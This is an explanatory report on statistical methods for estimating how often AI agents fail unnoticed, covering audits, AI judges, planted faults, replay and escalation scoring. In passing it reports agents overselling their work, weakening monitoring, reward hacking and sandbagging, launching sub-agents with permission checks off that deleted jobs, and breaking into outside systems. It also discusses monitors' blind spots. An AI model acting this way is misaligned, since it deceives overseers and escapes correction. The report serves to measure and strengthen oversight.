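
### 500 tasks out of 9,700

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks in a month and escalates 300 of them. Before looking at the other 9,700, the company should write down what counts as a failure. Otherwise reviewers will decide case by case and may excuse work that looks competent.

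Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a written scoring guide to study how often coding agents oversell their success. One agent, for example, said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. The guide defined the behaviour, set out a decision procedure with worked examples, and let the judge mark a case as a "tough call". A case counted as severe only if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

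The company then picks 500 of the 9,700 tasks at random. Its reviewers should not know whether the agent or any automatic check considered a task successful, because people who know that every task has passed will expect to find nothing. Mixing in some escalated tasks helps to hide which ones passed. Reviewers also need more evidence than the agent's own summary to recognise a failure, so they may have to run the code or compare a promised refund with the company's policy.

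If 10 of the 500 tasks failed, the failure rate in the sample is 2%, and the estimate for all the unflagged tasks is

10/500 × 9,700 = 194 silent failures.

The 95% interval runs from about 106 to 353, because a random sample can contain more or fewer failures than its share.

Adding this estimate to the failures found through the intervention log gives an estimated total. If 120 of the 300 escalated tasks were real failures, the agent failed on about 314 tasks in all, or 3.1%, and the catch rate was about 38%. Without the audit, the true failure rate could have been anywhere from 1.2% to 98.2%. The audit narrows that range to about 2.3% to 4.7%.

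The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many tasks people audit, and very little on how many the agent handled. An audit of 500 tasks would estimate the failure rate about as precisely even if there were a million unflagged tasks. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many audits.

Even if none of the 500 tasks failed, the agent might still have silent failures. If a share *u* of unflagged tasks fail, the chance that 500 random ones all succeed is (1 − *u*)⁵⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *u* is about 3/500, or 0.6%, so there could be up to about 58 silent failures among the 9,700 tasks. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which says that after *n* random cases without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

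Zhang found severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakened monitoring or review of its work without permission, in 1.9% of the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff. Even if 0.0% means no cases at all, by the rule above the true rate for staff sessions could be as high as about one in 1,200. The difference between the two groups shows why a company should audit its own agent's work instead of relying on a failure rate measured elsewhere.

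### Looking harder where mistakes cost more

A simple random sample contains few of the tasks that could do the most damage, because most tasks are routine. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger monitoring where the stakes are high, where an action is hard to reverse, or where the agent has a lot of freedom, for example to choose its own tools. A company can use the same criteria to decide which tasks to audit more heavily.

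In the table, 700 of the 9,700 unflagged tasks involved a payment or a deletion. The company audits half of those and one in 60 of the rest.

| | Payments and deletions | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged tasks | 700 | 9,000 |
| Audited | 350 | 150 |
| Chance of selection | 1/2 | 1/60 |
| Failures found | 14 | 3 |
| Weight of each failure | 2 | 60 |
| **Estimated failures** | **28** | **180** |

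The estimated total is 208. Without the weights, scaling up from 17 failures in 500 audits would give 330, which is far too high because risky tasks are overrepresented in the sample.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds up the failures found in an audit, weighting each by one divided by its chance of selection. A failure with a one-in-60 chance is selected in one audit out of 60 on average and counts as 60 when it is, so its average count is one. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the company has misjudged which tasks are risky.

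With a simple random sample of 500, the company would have audited only about 36 payments and deletions. It would probably have found one or two of the 28 failures among all payments and deletions, with a 23% chance of finding none. However, the weighted audit gives a less certain estimate of total failures, because each routine failure it finds adds 60 to the estimate. A company that cares most about severe failures should accept this and report the two groups separately.

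Anthropic's internal monitoring also uses unequal sampling rates, but an AI monitor reads the samples. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's own report, the monitor read 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools, and 0.02% of the rest. A problem found in these groups would have a weight of 4, 500 or 5,000, respectively.

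According to the same account, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picks requests independently, an incident spread over 100 requests has about an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. Weighting would still give the right answer on average, but most monthly estimates would be zero and a few would be 500 or more.

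Weighting cannot correct for cases that an audit had no chance of selecting. In another incident in the report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

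A company may also leave cases off the list without realising it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, which found three break-ins to real companies' systems. A fourth break-in was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked, so auditing more of the 141,000 would not have found it. Staff found it while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

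Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that misses up to about half of such incidents could still have found all four. It might miss even more of the incidents that are harder to recognise than the known ones.

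### Two reviewers and the failures neither found

Comparing what two reviewers found is another way to estimate what reviewers missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same tasks. The first finds 40 failures, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40. If that reviewer also found half of all the failures, the total is 60:

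40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different failures, so about 10 remain. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 50 to about 70.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find the failures the first reviewer found than the ones the first missed. This is often false, even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some failures are more obvious than others. For example, if half of 100 failures are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, each list has about 45 failures. The lists have 32 or 33 in common, so the estimated total is about 62 instead of 100. The estimate also leaves out any failures that neither reviewer could recognise.

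The error is likely to be worse when both reviewers are copies of the same AI model, or similar models. If each reviewer finds 40 failures and 38 are the same, the estimated total is about 42, which is how many they found between them. The audit would look complete even if both reviewers had missed many of the same failures.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote METR's finding that a GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Two reviewers with that habit would probably accept the same excuses and miss the same failures.

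A person and a security scanner would make a better pair, since they look for problems in different ways. But if the reviewers are too different, the estimate will be too high. If one checks only security and the other only calculations, they might find 40 and 30 failures with five in common, and the estimate would rise to 240. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers seldom raise the same one. The company should therefore confirm that each failure is real before comparing the lists.

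When the reviewers are similar, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. If it shows that many failures are still missing, the company has good reason to keep looking, but if it shows few, a random audit by someone with more time and better evidence would be a much stronger check.

### Evidence from failures somebody noticed

Testing a monitor on known failures is convenient because they are already on file, but it measures the miss rate only for failures that somebody noticed. For example, the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier applies only to overeager actions that had already been noticed.

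Suppose there were 1,000 overeager actions, and employees noticed the 200 obvious ones but not the 800 subtle ones. If the classifier missed 17% of the obvious actions and half of the subtle ones, its real miss rate would be about 43%. A test set built from the noticed actions would give 17%, and collecting more of them would make that estimate look more precise without correcting it.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a broader set of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. People could also audit a sample of the actions it allowed, to look for overeager ones that nobody had noticed. If only one action in 1,000 was overeager, the whole set would contain about ten, so it would make sense for reviewers to concentrate on deletions and uploads.

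Counting only flagged cases can also distort a comparison between two systems. Anthropic reported serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. The table shows how such figures could arise even if the two modes were almost equally harmful.

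| Invented example | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 60 |
| **Share of flagged sessions** | **6.3%** | **2.4%** |
| Unflagged sessions with serious harm | Unknown | Unknown |

This could happen if sessions in auto mode were longer and contained more for the safety system to flag. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, in which case auto mode would be even safer than the published figures imply. Knowing the total number of sessions in each mode and auditing a random sample of the unflagged ones would resolve most of the doubt. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids this particular problem because every tester saw a planted dangerous command.

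### Fifty transcripts a week

People at AI companies read a tiny fraction of what their agents do. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gathered the published figures. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week. Automatic filters and AI summaries narrow these down, and people review about 50, or one flagged transcript in 2,000.

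The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that the internal platform Anthropic's staff use most produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore review between one in a million and one in two million of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of internal coding agents' work at OpenAI went to review.

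Reviewing the 50 transcripts can show that particular flags were right and may prevent harm. It gives almost no information about what the monitors missed, because all 50 were flagged. It also doesn't show what share of the 100,000 flags were right, because the filters select the most worrying ones.

Anthropic has since expanded this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This leaves fewer transcripts unmonitored, but it doesn't measure how often the monitors are wrong.

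If people also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a week, they would have read 2,600 after a year. If about 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, as in the public sessions that Zhang studied, they would find around 47 cases, enough for a useful estimate. But if they looked for sabotage and found none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.12% on its rate. With 50 million transcripts a week, that limit still allows nearly 58,000 weekly cases.

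To show that a failure occurs in fewer than one transcript in a million, people would have to read about three million random transcripts without finding that failure. Random human audits are therefore practical for measuring common mistakes, but not for ruling out rare catastrophes.

### Correcting an AI judge

AI judges can read far more logs than people can, but a company that counts their verdicts without correcting for their errors may get a very wrong estimate. Hall and Thompson tested several models on logs that METR's human reviewers had labelled. When the models wrongly flagged 5% of sound logs, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on how its work is scored, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

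Those are good results, but false alarms add up when misbehaviour is rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, such a judge flags 800 of them and 4,950 of the others. The raw count of 5,750 is almost six times the true number, and about six in seven flags are wrong. Hall and Thompson conclude that these judges are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't seem feasible when catching nearly every case is vital.

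In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate of 1% if the company knows the judge's error rates. Error rates from a benchmark may not be accurate enough, because the benchmark's failures can differ from natural ones. The sandbagging examples, for instance, typically came from telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning.

A better method is to have people label a random sample of the company's own cases, including some that the judge passed. In the next table, an AI judge reads all 9,700 unflagged tasks from the first example, and people check 500 of its verdicts.

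| Judge's verdict | Tasks | Checked by people | Real failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 600 | 150 | 42 | 168 |
| Sound | 9,100 | 350 | 1 | 26 |

The estimated total is again 194 failures, although the judge counted 600. People did as many reviews as in the first audit, but the standard error is about 34 failures instead of 61. The error is smaller because the judge put most of the failures into a small group, where people can count them efficiently. A poor judge would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it, as long as people label the tasks correctly.

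Without the second row, the company could not estimate how many failures the judge had missed, but the row is easy to neglect because its 350 reviews found only one. People should also repeat the check when either the judge or the agent changes. If the judge refuses to assess some transcripts, those need their own row. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review Hall and Thompson's logs at all.

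Human labels are still needed when the judge reads every case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the filters and stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 came from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to test the safeguards), and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This search had no sampling error, but people would still need to check some of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 passed to estimate how many high-risk ones it missed.

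### Cost and privacy

AI review can be expensive when the records are long. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on computing to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts, although some of the money went on analysing 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. At that rate, auditing 500 transcripts would cost about $150,000. Most audits should be far cheaper, because few support chats run to millions of words. If a person reviews the cases instead and needs 20 minutes for each, 500 cases take about 167 hours.

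Partnership on AI notes that monitoring an agent continuously can cost about as much as running it. A random audit is a cheaper way to estimate a failure rate, but it can't stop a harmful action in progress, so it doesn't replace monitoring of payments or deletions.

Privacy limits which cases a company can audit. Anthropic has agreed with some customers to keep none of their data, and it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Someone given the wrong refund deadline may not discover the mistake until the transcript has been deleted. With permission, a company could choose its audit sample straight away and keep only those records for longer.

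Auditing only the customers who agree can bias the result, because a bank that refuses may use the agent for different work than a hobbyist who accepts. Suppose 60% of sessions come from accounts that allow audits, and 2% of those sessions failed. If we know nothing about the other accounts, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 41.2%. If we can safely assume that their sessions fail at most twice as often, the upper limit falls to 2.8%. Customers who don't want to share their transcripts could audit a random sample themselves, using the same written definition of failure, and report only the counts.

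## What can planted failures and replay reveal?

When failures are rare, a random audit contains few of them, and reviewers may miss some of those. If a company plants failures itself, it knows how many there are and can count how many its reviewers catch. Replay tests whether the system would have failed if nobody had stepped in.

### 50 planted faults

Suppose a company inserts 50 faults into a coding agent's work before review, and the reviewers catch 20. Their catch rate *d* for planted faults is 20/50, or 40%. If they also find 30 real faults, and catch real faults at the same rate, the work contained about

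30 / 0.40 = 75 real faults,

of which they missed about 45. This is the same arithmetic as capture-recapture, with the planted faults as the marked fish. With only 50 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, so the total could be between about 55 and 110.

The estimate assumes that real faults are as hard to spot as planted ones. If the reviewers catch 40% of planted faults but only 20% of real ones, there are 150 real faults instead of 75. If they catch 60% of real ones, there are 50. The review results don't show which is true, and planting more faults of the same kind wouldn't help.

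The company can reduce this error by planting several kinds of fault and estimating the number of each separately. Suppose 25 of the planted faults are obvious and 25 are subtle, and reviewers catch 16 of the obvious ones and 4 of the subtle ones. If the 30 real faults they found were 20 obvious and 10 subtle, the estimate is 31 obvious and 63 subtle faults, or 94 in all.

Anthropic planted one failure, a dangerous command, for each of the 1,053 testers in its experiment. Planted failures measure only *d*. To measure *a*, the rate of needless interventions, a company also has to mix in cases it knows are sound and count how many the reviewers reject.

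### Weapons that aren't in the bag

Airports have planted failures on a large scale. Their software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projected item. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few of the projected items.

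The method depends on fictional threats being about as hard to spot as real ones. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, set out an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration to compare how screeners performed on each. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also run 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of those, a lower share than of the projected images.

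If screeners catch 90% of projected weapons but 79% of real ones, they miss 21% of real weapons, about twice the 10% their scores suggest. The covert tests also used planted weapons, so even the 79% figure may not apply to a smuggler who has prepared carefully.

The scores were still useful for comparing people, because screeners who caught more projected items also did better in the covert tests. But it took about 100 projections per screener to tell strong screeners from weak ones with moderate reliability. By the last half-year, when most scores were close to the maximum, it took 189. A company that planted two failures a month for each reviewer would need about four years to reach 100.

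The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires airport security directors to check these scores every month and retrain screeners who fall below a target. TSA replaces images that are too easy and reviews those that screeners miss too often, in case they are unrealistically hard. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published no scores because the data were sensitive and incomplete. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports had sent no data.

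### Samples with a known answer

A 1988 US law requires clinical laboratories to take part in proficiency testing unless they run only the simplest tests, as *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* explains. An outside body sends samples whose contents the laboratory doesn't know, and laboratories that don't take part can face sanctions.

The staff usually know that the sample is a test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how this can inflate the results. A laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although it would analyse a routine sample once. Anecdotal reports also describe laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments for a test. A *blind* test avoids this by hiding both the right answer and the fact that the sample is a test.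 In a 1977 study of forensic laboratories, false positives and false negatives were more common on blind samples than on samples known to be tests.

The Houston Forensic Science Center runs one of the best-documented blind testing programmes. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center added 973 test cases to its normal work between September 2015 and December 2018. They included blood tubes with a known alcohol level and drugs that police had planned to destroy. Analysts completed 901 of the cases, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests.

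In another 40 cases, firearms examiners knew they were being checked. Analysts apparently believed the remaining 810 completed cases were real. By the rule of three, no errors in 810 cases means a true error rate below about 0.4%, at least for cases of similar difficulty.

But the scoring was lenient in places. A fingerprint case could pass even if the analyst found no prints, provided the steps were correct. In one drug case, both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked a ticked box that asked for fingerprint processing. The laboratory added another check as a result, but the case doesn't appear among the errors, because the standard for drug cases was whether the analyst identified the right substance. An AI company could make the same mistake by scoring only whether a reviewer spotted the planted bug, not whether anyone then fixed it.

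### From software checks to human reviewers

Software engineers call the method *error seeding*. Harlan Mills proposed it at IBM in the early 1970s to estimate how many bugs remained in a program. A related method, mutation testing, automatically makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and counts how many make the program's tests fail.

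Planted faults can also show whether a check works. Wu found that 67 of the personal assistant's automatic checks had been running empty commands for months, so they could not have detected anything. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check raises an alarm.

In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed that AI companies test their whole review process by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden vulnerability, throughout their agents' activity. Each company would then report the share of planted flaws that got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

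Testing the whole process can give a very different result from testing the monitor alone. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws and its monitor flags 160 of them. Automatic filters pass 60 of those to people, who recognise 45 as real problems. The monitor caught 80% of the flaws, but the whole process caught 22.5%. Filtering could discard many real problems in practice, since people at Anthropic read only about one flagged transcript in 2,000.

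Apollo has tested the AI monitors for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, by planting failures of varying severity in real records of agents' work. But Pistillo and colleagues found that nobody had run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human review steps, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

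Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run, and counting how many they reject. They cite a trial in which participants' AI agents were each secretly assigned an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how much the agents influenced them, because some would have chosen the same option anyway.

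Their other measure is the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run was not shut down for another 2.5 hours. A monitor twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes, so OpenAI had much more to gain from a quicker shutdown.

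Planted flaws are a good way to measure these delays because the company knows exactly when each one began. But the average delay includes only flaws that somebody caught, just as test drivers' reaction times include only drivers who reacted, so the company should also publish the share of planted flaws that nobody caught. A sudden rise in flags could make the delays much longer. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

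### When reviewers suspect a test

People and AI models can behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted failures to overstate how many real failures a company catches. The TSA had this problem with its own covert tests. In 2015 a contractor repeated them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests. Officials thought the local tests had been hard to keep secret, partly because airports struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

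A later GAO report, from 2019, describes the remedies. One TSA office began waiting until just before a test to tell the airport's security director about it. Its testers went to several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word spreads quickly. The office also chose airports at random and excluded results from officers it had already tested with the same item. Another office varied the time of day and barred airports from using their own staff as testers.

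Houston's laboratory gave analysts a Starbucks gift card for correctly identifying a test and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess. The analysts had noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer, a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Staff who prepared the samples learned to write more messily, sometimes with their non-dominant hand. But Hundl and colleagues report that the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. A company that copied this approach should publish its catch rate with and without the failures that reviewers recognised as tests.

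Planting failures can help by making reviewers more alert. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of bags partly because real weapons are so rare that screeners might otherwise stop expecting them. In Buser and colleagues' study, the software aimed to put a fictional item in 2.9% of bags. If planting makes reviewers more alert, the catch rate may fall once it stops.

Reviewers may also learn what planted failures look like. Scores at the European airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%, and removing images with visible signs of editing.

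An AI company could compare how often its reviewers catch new and familiar types of planted fault. If they caught 80% of the familiar types and 45% of the new ones, the 45% would probably be a better guide to how often they would catch failures they had never seen. Basing some of the planted faults on real failures that took months to find would also make the test more realistic.

A planted fault that nobody catches could also end up in real work. Projected weapons don't carry this risk because they exist only on the screen. Houston keeps a list of staff and purchased DNA profiles so that test samples don't enter the national DNA database. It also registers test fingerprints under fictitious names in the local database and creates only types of case that analysts don't search in the state or national databases. A company that plants faults in code could use a separate copy of the project,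 record every planted fault, and block the release until someone has removed them all. It should also exclude these faults from its failure statistics and from the data it uses to train agents.

Planted failures can teach reviewers to dismiss real ones. A screener who has only seen fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that the alarm was not a test. Buser and colleagues therefore consider covert tests with real items necessary in addition to projected images.

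### What the car would have done

Planted failures show what share of failures people catch, but not which of their real interventions were necessary. Replay can estimate this by simulating what would have happened without the intervention. Waymo used replay to decide which interventions to report to California, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains the method.

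The simulator starts from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data at the moment the driver took over. It runs the software version the car was using and calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. If that path crosses the recorded path of another road user, there might have been a collision. But the other road user might have reacted differently, so a second simulation uses a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a crash.

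Suppose a Waymo car starts slowing for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the test driver takes over and speeds up again. In the first simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the car behind runs into it, because the driver behind never had to brake in real life. In the second simulation, that driver can brake.

Schwall and colleagues applied this to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, most of it in 2019 with a test driver. They counted 47 contacts with other vehicles or people, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been worse without the takeover. Eight of the 47 were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated.

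Replay also revealed a problem that the actual contacts did not. In four cases, another vehicle tried to pass a Waymo car on the right as the Waymo car prepared to turn right. The test driver took over each time, so there was no collision, but in the simulations the Waymo car turned and the two vehicles collided.

More than 99.9% of disengagements in the Phoenix study produced no simulated contact. Since at least 27 did, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. In California, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles that year. The roads were different, and the Phoenix study also used a broader definition, counting every time autonomous mode switched off, including for routine reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a much higher collision share, about one in five, but it covers only reported manual disengagements.

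This count covers only contacts, so a takeover that stopped the car from running a red light at an empty junction would look needless. The results also depend on assumptions about other people. In one simulation, the Waymo car stopped for an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane, which hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react. If that driver had swerved, the cars might not have collided. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". They used a model that gives one response to each situation, but note that a range of responses is possible. If 30 of 100 simulated drivers crashed, the takeover could count as 0.3 of a prevented collision.

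For a software agent, replay would mean restoring a copy of the files as they were when the user interrupted and letting the agent continue. An agent may act differently each time, so the company should repeat the run. If the agent deleted the wrong folder in 6 of 20 runs, there is about a 30% chance that the interruption prevented that mistake. The company would need stand-ins for live services and a simulated user to answer the agent's questions.

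Replay and planted failures can together estimate every unknown in the formula for the intervention rate, if planted and real failures are equally hard to spot. Suppose people intervene in 100 of 10,000 tasks, and replay shows that 60 of those would have failed. If people catch 40% of planted failures, the agent failed on about 60/0.40 = 150 tasks, and about 90 of those failures were silent. The other 40 interventions were needless, so *a* is about 0.4%.

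### The agent in the background

Replay alone can't find the 90 silent failures, because it starts from an intervention and nobody intervened in those cases. For example, if neither the car nor the driver noticed a cyclist, there is no takeover to simulate.

Running an agent in the background, which engineers often call *shadow mode*, can find some of the failures that nobody notices. A person does the job as usual while the agent receives the same information and records what it would have done, without doing it. If an employee tells a customer that the refund deadline is 30 days and the agent would have said 60, the disagreement exposes the error, even though the customer would probably have believed the agent.

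Suppose an agent runs in the background on 1,000 refund requests and disagrees with the employee on 50. Reviewers find that the agent was wrong in 30 of those, the employee was wrong in 12, and both answers were acceptable in eight. The company should also check some of the 950 cases where they agreed, because both could be wrong. If a random sample of 190 contains two such errors, there are probably about ten among the 950. The agent's estimated failure rate is then 4%, compared with 3% if the company counted only the disagreements.

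Houston's laboratory makes a similar comparison between people. In a *blind verification*, a second firearms examiner studies the same evidence without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. The two examiners disagreed on at least one item in eight of 40 cases, and settled every disagreement by discussion. Over the same period, examiners completed all 25 planted firearms cases satisfactorily. Blind verification revealed differences of judgement that the planted cases had not. This shows why a company shouldn't assume an agent is wrong whenever it disagrees with an employee.

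The method works best for single decisions. In a long task, the agent and the person may soon be in different situations. If a programmer edits one file and the agent would have edited another, the programmer's next step no longer shows what the agent should do next. The company could let the agent finish in a separate copy of the project and compare the results, but that would be much more expensive.

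The comparison also stops when the agent takes over the job, because there are no more human decisions to compare it with. A company could keep the comparison going by sending a random 2% of requests to employees and running the agent on the same requests in the background. At 10,000 requests a month, employees would handle 200. The requests have to be chosen at random, because if employees received only those the agent found difficult, the comparison would leave out cases where the agent was confidently wrong.

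## How should the decision to escalate be scored?

A company has to score each decision on whether to escalate against what the case needed, because no escalation rate is good in itself. A support bot that hands over 10% of its chats is doing well if it would have got those chats wrong, and badly if they are the easy ones.

The comparison can reveal two kinds of error. In a missed escalation, the agent keeps a case it should have passed to a human and gets it wrong. In a needless escalation, the agent passes a case to a human that it would have got right.

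### Two agents that escalate 10%

Suppose two agents would each get 100 of the same 1,000 cases wrong if they worked alone, and each escalates 100 cases. The selective agent is good at recognising which cases it will get wrong, while the random agent's choices are no better than chance.

| | Selective agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 100 | 100 |
| Escalations that were needed | 80 | 10 |
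| Needless escalations | 20 | 90 |
| Missed escalations | 20 | 90 |
| Error rate among kept cases | 2.2% | 10% |

The selective agent misses 20% of the cases that needed a human, and the random agent misses 90%. Of the 900 cases that didn't need one, the selective agent escalates 2.2% and the random agent 10%. A company has to report both the miss rate and the rate of needless escalations, because an agent can bring the first to zero by escalating every case, or the second by escalating none.

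To calculate these rates, the company needs the right answer to every case and the answer the agent would have given to each case it escalated. To get the agent's answers, the company can make it finish the escalated cases on a test set, or run it in shadow mode in live work.

The company also needs a written rule for what counts as an escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into small programs that check an agent's replies, includes a program for customer service. It checks whether the conversation warranted a human and whether the agent's last reply connected the customer with one, and the agent passes only if both are true or neither is. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as connecting the customer, but giving out a phone number does not.

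A check like this ignores timing, which can matter a lot. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When the AI handed a chat to a human because the question was beyond its abilities, customers came back about as often, and rated the service about as highly, as when a human handled the whole chat. When the handover came only after software detected that the customer was frustrated or sceptical, chats took longer and service was worse. Those customers may have had harder problems to begin with. But a score that gives full credit for any warranted escalation would treat the two handovers as equally good.

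### Error among the cases an agent keeps

Many agents can state how confident they are in an answer. A company can then rank the cases by confidence, let the agent keep those above some cut-off, and send the rest to people. The *risk–coverage curve* plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of cases the agent keeps on the horizontal axis and the error rate among them on the vertical axis.

At the right-hand end, the agent keeps every case, so the curve shows its ordinary error rate, 10% in the example. Further left, the agent escalates more cases. The selective agent's curve drops steeply because it escalates its least confident cases first, and those contain most of its mistakes. The random agent's curve stays flat at 10% because removing cases at random leaves the same proportion of mistakes. An agent that escalated all its mistakes first would reach zero errors while keeping 90% of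 the cases.

The curve doesn't show which cut-off to use, because that depends on what reviews and failures cost. The table shows the selective agent at different cut-offs along its curve. Each review costs $5, reviewers get every case right, and the total is for 1,000 cases.

| Share kept | Failures | Error among kept cases | Total if a failure costs $30 | Total if it costs $100 | Total if it costs $1,000 |
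|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | $3,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 90% | 20 | 2.2% | **$1,100** | $2,500 | $20,500 |
| 80% | 10 | 1.25% | $1,300 | **$2,000** | $11,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.4% | $2,560 | $2,700 | **$4,500** |

For the same agent, the best of these escalation rates is 10% if failures are cheap, 20% if they are moderately expensive and 50% if they are very expensive. Going from 10% to 20% adds 100 reviews, which cost $500 in total, and prevents ten failures, so it is worthwhile if a failure costs more than $50.

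For a single case, the earlier rule for when an agent gains by escalating applies, with every failure now counted. The agent should keep a case only if its chance of being right is at least

1 − (cost of a review / cost of a failure).

If a review costs $5 and a failure costs $100, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 95%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold costs the least if the agent's confidence is accurate, and that costs rise as consistent overconfidence or underconfidence grows.

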